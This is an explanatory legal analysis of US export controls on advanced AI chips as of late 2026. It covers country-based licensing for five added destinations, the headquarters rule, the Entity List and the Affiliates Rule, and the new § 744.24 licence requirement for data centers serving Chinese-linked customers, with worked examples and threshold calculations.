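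Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor bought a server with eight H100 chips in 2024, when Malaysia was not on any of the lists. It now wants to sell the server to a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur. Neither company has a foreign parent, and the buyer will use the server to run its own business software.

On 18 November 2026 the seller could have made the sale without applying for a US license. The sale was already an in-country transfer because the end user was changing, but Malaysia was not in Country Group D, the buyer was not restricted, and the planned use raised no concern. Only the worldwide requirement made a license necessary, and BIS was not enforcing it.

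On 19 November the same sale needed a license, unless one of the EAR's license exceptions covered it. The requirement applies to the new transfer, even though the server entered Malaysia lawfully without a license. The company in Johor can keep the server and use it as before without a license.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reported that BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case. Approval is therefore possible but not guaranteed for the buyer in Kuala Lumpur, so a carefully written contract would make delivery conditional on the license.

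Malaysia has its own permit system. EconoTimes reported, citing the Malaysian trade ministry, that the permits introduced in July 2025 apply to high-performance US AI chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. On that description, the company in Johor needs a US license to sell the server to a company in Kuala Lumpur, but no Malaysian export permit. Selling it to a company in Warsaw instead would require a Malaysian permit but no destination-based US license.

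Repairs can be more awkward than sales because the item crosses a border twice. If the company in Johor sends a faulty accelerator to a depot in Singapore, the trips there and back are both reexports to listed countries. Before 19 November, the destination did not trigger a license requirement for either trip. Now each trip needs a license or an exception that covers it. Using a depot in Japan would remove this requirement only for the outbound trip, because the repaired accelerator would still have to return to Malaysia.

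### Goods already on the way

The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, three days after BIS put the text on public display. To avoid disrupting shipments already en route, BIS included a savings clause, which Morrison Foerster describes as conditional and lasting 30 days for qualifying shipments. Counted from the effective date, the 30 days end on 19 December 2026.

BIS clauses of this kind normally protect goods that were aboard a carrier on the effective date under an actual order. A signed contract is not enough if the server is still in its rack, so the clause is of little use to the company in Johor. It is more useful to a supplier whose servers were at sea between Taiwan and Singapore when the rule took effect, if the shipment meets the conditions and is completed in time.

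The 30 days are separate from a 90-day period in the rule for data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or D:5 countries and want to continue. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licenses, but under the rule a seller with an unshipped order for Malaysia does not get this grace period.

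### The dispute over the choice of countries

The only reason BIS gave for adding the five countries is the risk that chips sent there will be diverted. BIS described this risk as "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and as "unacceptable" in the background section. The first term compares the five with other countries, while the second is a judgment that could depend on how much diversion BIS is willing to accept. Neither shows what happened in any of the five. The BIS press release explains the control on remote computing and does not mention the five countries.

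The main complaint in Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) is that BIS published no country-by-country account of its evidence. Singapore is a center for distributing technology, Malaysia and Thailand have complex electronics supply chains, and Brazil is a large market, but none of this shows that a country tolerates illegal diversion. The objection is fair but limited, because BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, and a country can be a common route for smugglers without its government tolerating them. Still, without some account of the evidence, a listed country cannot tell what it would have to fix.

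Public reporting suggests why some of the five destinations may be listed. The rule came out during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of violating the chip controls. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and of suspicions that some of the chips went to China. Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix later left the country lawfully. Bureaucracy Times points out that the rule does not name Megaspeed as its cause. Even if the Megaspeed case did prompt the rule, it would not explain why Brazil is listed.

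The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) also criticizes the rule for not explaining why Brazil is on the list. It suggests that the most likely reason is a project under construction at the northeastern port of Pecém, where TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, is to have a large data center. This is plausible, but it does not explain why BIS would need a license requirement for the whole country. Chips going to ByteDance itself already needed a license under the headquarters rule, and the new control on data centers covers many cases in which a Brazilian operator owns the chips and rents them to a Chinese customer. A countrywide requirement adds most when the seller does not know who will use the chips, because it applies regardless of what the seller knows.

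Bureaucracy Times also questions whether more licensing is the right remedy, given the burden on companies and the alternative of better enforcing existing controls. Someone prepared to smuggle servers from Malaysia to China is already breaking the law and will not apply for a license to move them between two Malaysian companies first. The cost and delay will therefore fall on honest sellers in Johor, and BIS staff will have to spend time on their applications that they could have spent tracing missing chips.

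One reply is that the license requirement makes violations much easier to prove, although BIS has not made the argument in these terms. Before November, a chain of sales inside Malaysia could be lawful at every step until the last, and BIS would have had to show that an earlier seller knew where the server was going. Now each unlicensed sale to a company that is not American-owned can itself be a violation. The applications will also give BIS the names of buyers it would otherwise never have learned. How useful this is depends on whether BIS has enough people to read the applications and check on the buyers. If it does not, the requirement will mostly produce paperwork about the companies least likely to divert anything.

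Smugglers can also get around a list of named countries by moving to a country that is not on it. The Secretary can add countries in response, but the evidence for a new listing is likely to come from chips that have already gone missing.

In the region, the concern is more about having to choose between the United States and China. EconoTimes quotes Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who expects it to get "progressively harder" for companies to work with both until they have to decide. The rule does not require that choice. A Malaysian company can keep its Chinese customers and still apply for a license, although a large Chinese clientele may weaken its application. Singapore's ministries responded by discussing the rule's scope with US officials and looking for ways to keep what they call trusted access to advanced chips, both for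 Singaporean companies and for legitimate foreign businesses operating there.

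## Buyers that need a license wherever they are

Several rules depend on who the buyer is, who owns it or what it plans to do with the goods, so the hosting company in Warsaw could need a US license even to sell its server to another company in the city. The broadest of these rules for AI chips, the headquarters rule, requires a license to supply a controlled AI chip anywhere outside the United States to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

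### How the headquarters rule works

The October 2022 controls covered chips going to China, so a Chinese company could still install them in a data center elsewhere. BIS addressed this in its 2023 revision by requiring a license based on where the buyer was headquartered. The requirement, in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered both the more powerful .a chips and the weaker .b chips.

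The rule refers to where a company has its headquarters, which need not be where it is registered:

| Buyer | Does the headquarters rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Warsaw subsidiary of a Beijing company | Yes, through its parent |
| Company registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Shenzhen | Yes, on the plain wording |
| Shanghai branch of a German company | No, but the shipment needs a license because it is going to China |
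| Warsaw company that a Chinese citizen living in Poland owns personally | No, on the plain wording, because it has no parent company |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a California company with a Beijing parent | Yes, even if the exclusion for American companies removes the destination requirement |

In the last case, a seller who sees an American name and stops checking there could miss the parent in Beijing.

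Joint ventures are harder to classify. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives no ownership percentage. If a Chinese and a German company each own half of a Warsaw data center, one could argue that it has two ultimate parents or none. BIS (2024) did set an ownership threshold in its revised policy for reviewing license applications, which favored certain buyers only if no company from Macau or a D:5 country owned a majority of them. That threshold affects how BIS reviews an application, not whether a seller must file one. A seller to an evenly split joint venture should therefore ask BIS or apply for a license.

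It is also unclear whether a license is needed when a Chinese-owned dealer in Berlin buys a server for a German customer. BIS says the requirement covers items "for" restricted companies, and "for" could refer to the dealer or only to its customer. Because the dealer will own and receive the server, it is safer to assume that the sale needs a license.

### The doubt over 2025 and 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide license requirement for .a chips, which made a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers redundant. In January 2025, BIS therefore moved the part of the headquarters rule covering .a chips from § 744.23 into the new worldwide paragraph in § 742.6. The part covering .b chips stayed in § 744.23.

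The doubt arose when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements in May 2025. The worldwide paragraph, as it still appeared in the eCFR in June 2026, did not mention headquarters or parent companies. If a seller disregarded the worldwide requirement, no other rule in § 742.6 covered an H100 going to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore. A weaker .b chip going to the same company clearly required a license under § 744.23.

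In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS stated that the headquarters rule had continued to apply to .a chips and that sellers still needed licenses unless one of a few license exceptions applied. BIS reasoned that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and so was not one of the new requirements it had stopped enforcing. On this view, the worldwide paragraph remained enforceable for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and BIS had suspended it only for other buyers.

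Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened," circulated in Washington two days before the guidance. The memo alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips unrestricted. Citing Bloomberg, the article also reported that officials spent the week after the guidance disputing whether their own policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The article put the possible gap at nearly 18 months, but only about a year passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the guidance.

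BIS has the better legal argument. It never repealed the worldwide requirement during that year, so an unlicensed sale of an H100 to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore broke the regulation as written. The seller would have to argue that BIS had promised not to enforce it, which is a weak defense because BIS had referred to "new" requirements and this one dated from 2023. Still, the confusion was understandable, because BIS had removed the only sentence that stated the headquarters rule for .a chips and took a year to explain that the rule had survived. Morrison Foerster also says it was unclear after May 2025 which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid, particularly those that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations.

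The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide requirement and kept the headquarters rule. In the preamble, BIS wrote that chips for these companies require a license "at present" and called the new data center control a "logical extension" of that requirement. The list of restricted destinations is now in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1). A seller who needs the exact citation for the headquarters rule can look first in the rest of that paragraph and then in § 744.23.

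### Chips already in a data center

If BIS was right about the year before the guidance, some data centers received chips without the required license. Continuing to run the chips could then have been unlawful, because the EAR also forbid people to use, store or service an item they know was supplied unlawfully.

To prevent a sudden shutdown, BIS specified that "until further notice" the guidance does not require "bona fide" data center operators to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of such chips if their activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, reads this as covering data centers that may have received chips without a valid license.

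The paragraph helps the operator more than the supplier. BIS did not forgive the original sale, and it referred readers to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing a violation. BIS also did not define "bona fide", so an operator that bought through a shell company to hide its Chinese parent should not rely on the paragraph.

"Disposal" also probably doesn't let the operator sell the chips. The EAR's general ban on dealing in unlawfully supplied items lists selling, transferring and disposing of them as separate acts, which suggests that disposal here means scrapping. Even if disposal did include selling, the sale would be a new reexport or in-country transfer and would have to meet the rules in force on that day. The guidance lets the operator keep servicing its machines, but a replacement accelerator from abroad is a new reexport to a restricted buyer and would also have to meet the rules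 in force at the time.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names companies, research institutes and other parties abroad that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. According to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the agency created the list in February 1997 to address nuclear proliferation and has since broadened it to other concerns. A committee of representatives from several US departments can add an entry by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove or change one.

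Each entry states which items need a license and how BIS will review applications. The requirement may cover every item subject to the EAR, including cables and ordinary network switches that could otherwise be sold without a license. It applies when a listed company is a party to the transaction in any of the usual roles, and most license exceptions are unavailable. The hosting company in Warsaw therefore has to check its buyer and any freight forwarder or other intermediate consignee against the list.

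A branch is part of the same legal entity as its head office, so a listed company's branch in the same country is covered even if it trades under another name. Because a subsidiary is a separate legal entity, it is covered only if BIS lists it separately, under the standard that BIS used until September 2025 and now uses again.

For controlled AI chips, the Entity List and the headquarters rule overlap heavily when the listed company is Chinese. A sale to the unlisted Warsaw subsidiary of a listed Shenzhen company, for example, requires a license under the headquarters rule but not under the Entity List. The Entity List matters more when the listed company is based outside Group D:5, such as in Turkey or Singapore, because the headquarters rule does not cover that company.

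### Military buyers and supercomputers

Section 744.21 of the EAR restricts sales to military end users and for military end uses connected with certain countries, including China and Russia. Military end users include armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies, and companies whose work is meant to support military uses. BIS names some of them in its Military End-User List, but a company can meet the definition without being listed, so a seller that finds no match must still consider what it knows about the buyer's work. For example, a subsidiary that repairs radar for the Chinese navy can be a military end user even if its name sounds commercial.

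A chip sale to such a buyer will often need a license under the headquarters rule anyway. The military control can still change the outcome by removing license exceptions that might otherwise apply. In 2024, BIS specified that two exceptions written for AI chips cannot be used if another end-use or end-user control also requires a license. So a weaker chip that qualified for an exception when sold to a Chinese retailer's foreign subsidiary would need a license when sold to a military contractor's subsidiary.

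The supercomputer control in § 744.23 depends on use. It requires a license when the seller knows that certain chips or computers will go into a supercomputer that is in, or bound for, Macau or a D:5 country. The EAR define a supercomputer by its theoretical peak speed: at least 100 petaflops at double precision (64 bits) or 200 at single precision (32 bits), in a space of no more than 41,600 cubic feet. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion double-precision calculations a second, so it takes roughly 1,500 of them to reach the threshold:

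100,000 trillion ÷ 67 trillion ≈ 1,493 chips

A single used server has only eight chips, but the threshold applies to the whole supercomputer. A seller who knows that its server will become part of a supercomputer in China therefore needs a license, however few chips the server adds.

The supercomputer control can require a license for a sale even when the destination and headquarters rules do not. Suppose the hosting company sells to a German-owned firm in Berlin that assembles computing clusters. Neither of those rules requires a license for that buyer, but the supercomputer control does if the hosting company knows that the firm is building a supercomputer for an institute in China.

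It also covers some equipment too weak to fall under the main chip controls. Nvidia's V100, a data-center accelerator from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, which puts it outside 3A090. A dealer in old V100 servers may never have needed a license for an ordinary commercial sale, but could need one if the buyer is collecting thousands of them for a machine in China.

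### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

BIS said that treating subsidiaries as separate from their listed owners let a listed company set up a new company abroad and keep buying through it until BIS found and listed the new company too. In September 2025, BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50 percent or more. It did the same for the Military End-User List and for people and companies under certain US financial sanctions.

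The rule adds together the shares of all listed owners. In BIS's example, Company A owns 35 percent of Company C, and Company B owns 15 percent:

35% + 15% = 50%

If A and B are both listed, C is restricted, even though neither controls it alone. If the two listings have different terms, the stricter terms apply to C, regardless of which owner has the larger share. The same rule applies at each level of ownership, so if C owns half of Company D, D is restricted too, even though A and B's combined economic interest in D is only 25 percent.

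The hardest requirement for a small reseller is finding out who owns the buyer. BIS stated that a seller could be liable even if it did not know about the ownership. A seller that knew a listed company had a stake in the buyer, but could not determine its size, had to settle that question, obtain a license or find an applicable exception before going ahead.

BIS expected the change to be manageable because the US Treasury already uses a 50 percent test for financial sanctions, and companies have experience applying it. It forecast only about 170 more license applications a year from extending the Entity List and 30 from extending the military list. But these figures understate the work, because a seller has to investigate many buyers to find the few that need a license. A Polish hosting company with no American business may also never have built a sanctions program or applied the Treasury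 test. BIS acknowledged that the government's combined screening list would no longer identify every restricted company and that it can be hard to find out who owns a private company.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. BIS uses both "through" and "until" for the new date, which leaves it unclear whether the suspension covers 10 January itself, so a seller should avoid scheduling a delivery that might need a license under the rule for that day. BIS has not repealed the rule, so it will take effect again unless BIS extends the suspension.

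The difference for a reseller is as follows:

| Question about the buyer | During the suspension | If the rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on the Entity List or Military End-User List? | Must check | Must check |
| Do listed companies together own at least 50 percent? | No license on this ground alone | License required under the owners' listing |
| Does a listed company have a stake of unknown size? | No license on this ground alone, but a reason to look further | Must resolve it, get a license or use an exception |
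| Is its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country? | License required for controlled AI chips | License required for controlled AI chips |

The suspension therefore saves a seller of AI chips less work than a seller of ordinary electronics. Both can stop counting listed owners' shares for now, but the chip seller still has to trace the buyer's ownership to its ultimate parent. A listed owner also remains a warning sign during the suspension. Even if the buyer is legally separate from its listed owner, a seller who knows the buyer will pass the server to that owner is dealing with the listed company.

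A contract signed in December 2026 for delivery in late January should allow for the Affiliates Rule being back in force by delivery or not. The seller could ask the buyer to disclose at signing every stake a listed company holds in it, and make delivery conditional on a license if the rule is back in force.

### A sale from Japan to Singapore

Suppose a Japanese firm in Osaka wants to sell four used servers, each with eight H100s, to a company in Singapore. The company register shows that the buyer belongs to a holding company in Hong Kong. The seller then finds that the holding company belongs to a technology group headquartered in Shenzhen.

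The shipment from Osaka to Singapore is a reexport, and the Japanese firm is the reexporter. It needs a license for two independent reasons: Singapore is now a restricted destination, and the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. The exclusion for American companies does not help. A year or two earlier, the analysis would have been different:

| Delivery date | Requirement based on Singapore | Requirement based on the Chinese parent |
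|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | None | Yes, under § 744.23 |
| September 2025 | In the text, but BIS was not enforcing it | Yes, according to BIS, though others doubted it |
| July 2026 | In the text, but BIS was not enforcing it | Yes, as BIS had confirmed in May |
| December 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Ownership has to be traced to the ultimate parent because an intermediate owner can be misleading. If the Hong Kong holding company belonged to a Tokyo group, the ultimate parent would be Japanese, and the headquarters rule, on its plain wording, would not apply. The sale would still need a license because of Singapore.

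The sale would still need a license if the buyer collected the servers in Osaka and ran them in a rented room there. The Singapore requirement would not apply, since the servers would stay in Japan, which is not a restricted destination. But the end user would change, so the sale would be an in-country transfer, and the headquarters rule would require a license. Selling first to an independent Japanese dealer would not remove the license requirement if everyone involved knew that the servers were for the Singapore company.

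BIS may well refuse the license. The case-by-case review that EconoTimes reported for the five countries concerns the risk of diversion there, and the buyer's Chinese parent company is a separate concern. In 2024, BIS applied a presumption of denial to such buyers wherever they were. It reviewed some less sensitive chips case by case, but not data-center chips as powerful as the H100. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since changed the policy for certain chips, so the Japanese firm should check how the revised policy applies to an H100 for this buyer before turning away other offers.

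Suppose the group in Shenzhen is on the Entity List, and its listing covers all items subject to the EAR. The Singapore company is a separate legal entity and is not listed, so while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the group's listing does not by itself restrict sales to it. The Japanese firm needs a license for the servers, but might not need one for ordinary US-made network switches in the same order, if nothing suggests that they will go on to Shenzhen. If the Affiliates Rule returns on 10 January, the switches will need a license too.

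If the Japanese firm had delivered the servers in September 2025 without a license, the buyer could probably rely on BIS's guidance to keep running them, provided it is a bona fide data center operator. The Japanese firm would have no such assurance and would have to decide whether to disclose the sale to BIS. The buyer also could not quietly sell the servers to another company in Singapore, because that would be a new in-country transfer, like the resale in Johor. The servers' unlicensed arrival would be a further obstacle.

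## When a data center begins serving restricted customers

A Chinese-owned company needs a license to receive controlled AI chips anywhere in the world, but it may be able to use them without receiving them. For example, a Polish data center operator can own the chips, keep them in Warsaw and let a customer in Shenzhen run programs on them over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, § 744.24 of the EAR has required a license for large arrangements of this kind, even if the chips reached Warsaw years ago.

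### Renting before November 2026

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The position fits the definition of a reexport, which requires a shipment or transmission of the item, because a remote customer receives the results of a calculation and not the chip.

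BIS took a similar view of software on American servers. A foreign user could run it remotely without an export taking place, as long as the user could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could therefore use thousands of them abroad. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company under investigation over its chip purchases, equipped data centers in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips costing billions of dollars and rented the machines to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

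Many people thought BIS lacked the authority to stop such rentals. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that this perception helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House of Representatives. If enacted, the act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR.

BIS could already attach conditions to a license. From January 2026, companies seeking case-by-case review of exports of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to China or Macau also had to name any companies from certain places that would rent the machines remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists eight such places, including China and Russia. Neither measure applied to chips that had gone to a country like Poland without needing a license.

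Section 744.24 regulates the supply and use of the chip, not remote access directly, and the need for a license depends on whom the data center serves. Whoever supplies the chips or changes their use must apply for any required license, so the customer in Shenzhen doesn't have to.

### What the requirement covers

According to Morrison Foerster, § 744.24 applies to chips under 3A090.a and .b, computers under 4A090, the related .z products, and associated software and technology. High-bandwidth memory under 3A090.c is outside it. A person who exports, reexports or transfers a covered item needs a license if that person knows, at the time of the transaction, that two things are true of its destination:

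- The item will be used in a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to restricted customers.
- Those customers have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

The threshold applies to the data center's service, not to the size of the shipment. Suppose the hosting company in Warsaw sells its one server to a local data center that it knows rents a thousand H100s to a company in Shenzhen. The sale needs a license, although the server adds less than one percent to the data center's capacity. On the plain wording, this is true even if the Shenzhen company never uses that server.

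Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the seller cannot safely ignore a data center's published list of Chinese clients. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This inquiry is broader than the license test. A Chinese investor's 20 percent stake does not make a French customer restricted, but the investigation should still find the stake.

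A data center can also serve a restricted customer indirectly. If a broker in Dubai rents a thousand H100s and passes the capacity on to a company in Beijing, the Beijing company's status determines whether the restrictions apply. It is less clear whether a customer has indirect access when it buys a finished service, such as answers from an AI model, and never chooses or controls the machines. A data center that sells such services to large Chinese companies has good reason to ask BIS for guidance.

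The data center can be in any country, as *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also reported. An American owner is not exempt from this control. But the requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer abroad, and moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Virginia is none of these. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same thousand H100s in Virginia without triggering § 744.24.

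The requirement still applies to US-origin chips after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign product, which is why Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision. Under the de minimis test, a Mexican-built server going to Poland can ordinarily fall outside the EAR, but not if the seller knows about a restricted use. Morrison Foerster adds that knowledge "at any point in the supply chain" is enough, so a reseller could lose the de minimis allowance because of something an earlier party knew.

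### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3 chips

The 759th chip takes the total over the threshold. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a data center crosses the threshold with its 95th server, when it has 760 chips.

Newer equipment reaches the threshold with far fewer chips. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, each of which performs about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second:

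15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per chip

72 × 60,000 = 4,320,000 TPP per rack

12,000,000 ÷ 4,320,000 ≈ 2.8 racks

Two racks are below the threshold and three are above it. The chip's highest TPP at any precision counts, which gives four racks a total of 17,280,000. At 8 bits the same chip performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 40,000. An operator that used this lower figure would wrongly conclude that it could rent out four racks without a license.

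BIS justifies the control by the danger that restricted companies could train or run advanced AI models that support military and intelligence work. The threshold is low for a rule aimed only at training the largest models from scratch. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its largest language model of 2024, on more than 16,000 H100s, about 21 times the 760 that the threshold allows. A cluster of 760 can still train a smaller model, adapt an existing one or run a large one for many users. The low threshold is therefore consistent with BIS's stated concern, which includes running models as well as training them.

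Because TPP measures speed, the threshold is a poor measure of how much computing a customer gets. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it, even though it can do over a thousand times as much work as a company that exceeds it by renting 800 for one afternoon.

### Several sites and several customers

The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's machines between them. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network connections let them pool their machines, spread work and copy data so that they operate as a whole. If a Chinese customer rents 400 H100s in Warsaw and 400 in Frankfurt, each site provides 6,329,600 TPP. If the sites are linked, their combined total is 12,659,200 TPP and a license is needed.

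An internet connection can't be enough by itself if the sites must also operate as a whole, since almost every data center has one. Cloud companies that let customers shift work between regions are harder cases. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from those that serve everyone else. This would at least make it easier to show how much computing power the restricted customers can access.

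It is less certain whether several small customers count together, because BIS's preamble refers in one place to access for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but their combined 15,824,000 TPP does. An operator that wants to avoid a violation should count their TPP together.

This counting method does not add together the chips that one customer rents from unrelated operators with unlinked sites. A company in Shenzhen could rent 700 H100s from each of three such operators, for a total of 2,100, while each operator stayed below the threshold. If the customer connected the three sites itself, they might count as linked. The operators would then need a license only if they knew about the connection, and three competitors are unlikely to compare customer lists. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold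 and the counting method key subjects for public comments on the rule.

### Recommender systems and license review

The requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each person. BIS excludes them because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Brazilian data center would therefore not need a license under § 744.24 to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese shopping site for product recommendations.

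The exception depends on how the chips are used, but the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. Large Chinese internet companies often do both. An operator that relies on a customer's description of its business, without checking what the contract permits or watching for signs of other uses, may later have trouble showing that the exception applied.

The exception also covers only this control. If the shopping site wants to buy the chips for its own data center, the headquarters rule still requires a license.

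BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, without a presumption of denial. For H200 exports, according to ArentFox Schiff, BIS asked for the recipient's procedures for identifying its customers and preventing unauthorized remote access, along with a list of remote users. Applicants under § 744.24 should probably prepare similar evidence. A data center that cannot name the companies behind its largest accounts would struggle to supply either the procedures or the list.

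### When the customers change

When a data center begins serving restricted customers, BIS treats this as a change of end use, which is a form of in-country transfer even if the chip does not move. If the license requirement applied only on delivery, a data center could avoid it by truthfully telling its supplier that all its customers were European, waiting for the chips to arrive and then signing a contract with a company in Beijing.

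Suppose a company in Lisbon bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 and has rented them only to European customers. In 2027 it begins renting some to an AI developer in Beijing:

| Date | H100s rented to the Beijing company | Aggregate TPP | License needed under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 0 | 0 | No |
| March 2027 | 700 | 11,076,800 | No |
| June 2027 | 800 | 12,659,200 | Yes, before the increase |

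The June increase might be a single change in an online control panel. No machine crosses a border, changes owner or leaves its rack, so a compliance system that checks only sales and shipments would miss the increase. The company in Lisbon needs a limit in its ordering software that stops restricted customers from passing the threshold automatically.

A data center can also begin serving a restricted customer when an existing customer is sold. If a Shenzhen group buys a Paris company that rents 800 H100s, the data center is now serving a company whose ultimate parent is in China. Under the wording of BIS's preamble, the data center has started to provide a significant volume of computing power to a restricted company, even though it has changed nothing itself. A contract that requires large customers to give advance notice of a change of ownership would give the operator time to apply for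 a license or reduce the service.

BIS places the duty to get a license on the owner or operator of the data center "or other party making the transfer". According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies whether or not the holder of the chips took part in the original sale. A company that bought used servers from a bankrupt competitor has the same duty as one that ordered them from Nvidia's distributor.

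The owner and operator of the servers are often different companies. A bank may own the servers and lease them to a cloud company, which chooses the customers. The cloud company is the natural license applicant because it makes the change and knows who the customers are. But BIS also names the owner, so the bank has reason to want a lease that forbids service above the threshold without a license. In a colocation center, where customers install their own servers in rented space, the building operator may not know who uses the machines remotely. The server owner is then better placed to apply, and the building operator should at least have a contract that requires the server owner to do so.

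The original supplier does not have to apply for a license merely because its customer's business has changed. Selling the same data center another rack is different, because the new delivery is a separate transaction and the supplier may by then know about the restricted customers.

### Services that were already running

A data center that was already providing this much computing power to restricted companies before the rule came out must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 (90 days after 19 November 2026) to continue. Under BIS's wording, applying by that date is not enough. An operator that applies in mid-December leaves BIS about two months to decide.

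The 90-day grace period applies to continuing "these services", so relying on it for anything new is risky. A data center that rented 600 H100s to Chinese companies before the rule and raises the number to 900 in December was not above the threshold when the rule came out, so it needs a license before the increase. A supplier that delivers more chips during the 90 days is also making a new export, reexport or in-country transfer. If it knows about the restricted customers, it should not assume that the data center's grace period covers the delivery.

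An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". This wording is unusual, since violations of the EAR normally lead to penalties, and it may reflect a legal difficulty. If the chips stay in place and the same customers keep using them for the same work, there is no new shipment and arguably no change of end use. That leaves little for a license requirement on exports, reexports and transfers to cover. BIS can still refuse the data center its next delivery of chips, which is a serious threat because the business must replace its hardware every few years.

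The exception for recommender systems probably also covers existing services. BIS states it immediately after the 90-day requirement, without limiting it to new customers. An operator that serves only a Chinese retailer's recommender system should document that use before the deadline, in case BIS later questions why the operator did not apply.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

Lawyers disagree with BIS most about the legal status of earlier AI data centers that restricted companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements on this as "significant but contestable". If the chips needed a license when they arrived, the supplier and possibly the operator have a past violation to deal with, whereas an operator that lawfully rented out its chips before November only has to worry about future service.

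BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing headquarters rule and says in its press release that the aim is to bring protections for remote access closer to the controls on physical shipments. These are reasons for BIS to want the two sets of controls to match, but they do not establish that remote use already required a license, and an extension normally covers something the earlier rule did not.

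BIS has a better argument under the text of the headquarters rule, which Hogan Lovells describes as covering chips "destined to or for" a restricted company. If a Singapore company ordered 10,000 chips to fill a contract with one customer in Beijing, BIS could reasonably say the chips were for that customer, whoever owned them. The argument is much weaker if an ordinary cloud company bought chips for customers in general and later rented some to a Chinese one.

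The cloud-computing opinions support the operators. Wiley concludes that before the November 2026 rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access, even to places where exporting the chips would have required a license. An operator could reasonably have relied on a position that BIS stated in 2009 and repeated in 2014. BIS also refers to "new restrictions" on data centers in its own summary, which weakens any claim that the restrictions already applied. However, the opinions concerned the service, and a supplier who knew that chips were for a particular restricted company would still be responsible for delivering them.

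Wiley thinks the rule materially narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it. Renting 100 H100s to a restricted company still needs no license under § 744.24 if the data center has no other restricted customers. The 2009 opinion is therefore still useful for small rentals, but not as general guidance for the whole cloud business.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that in May 2026 BIS assured bona fide data centers they did not have to stop using their chips "because of this guidance". That assurance does not excuse them from the separate duty under § 744.24.

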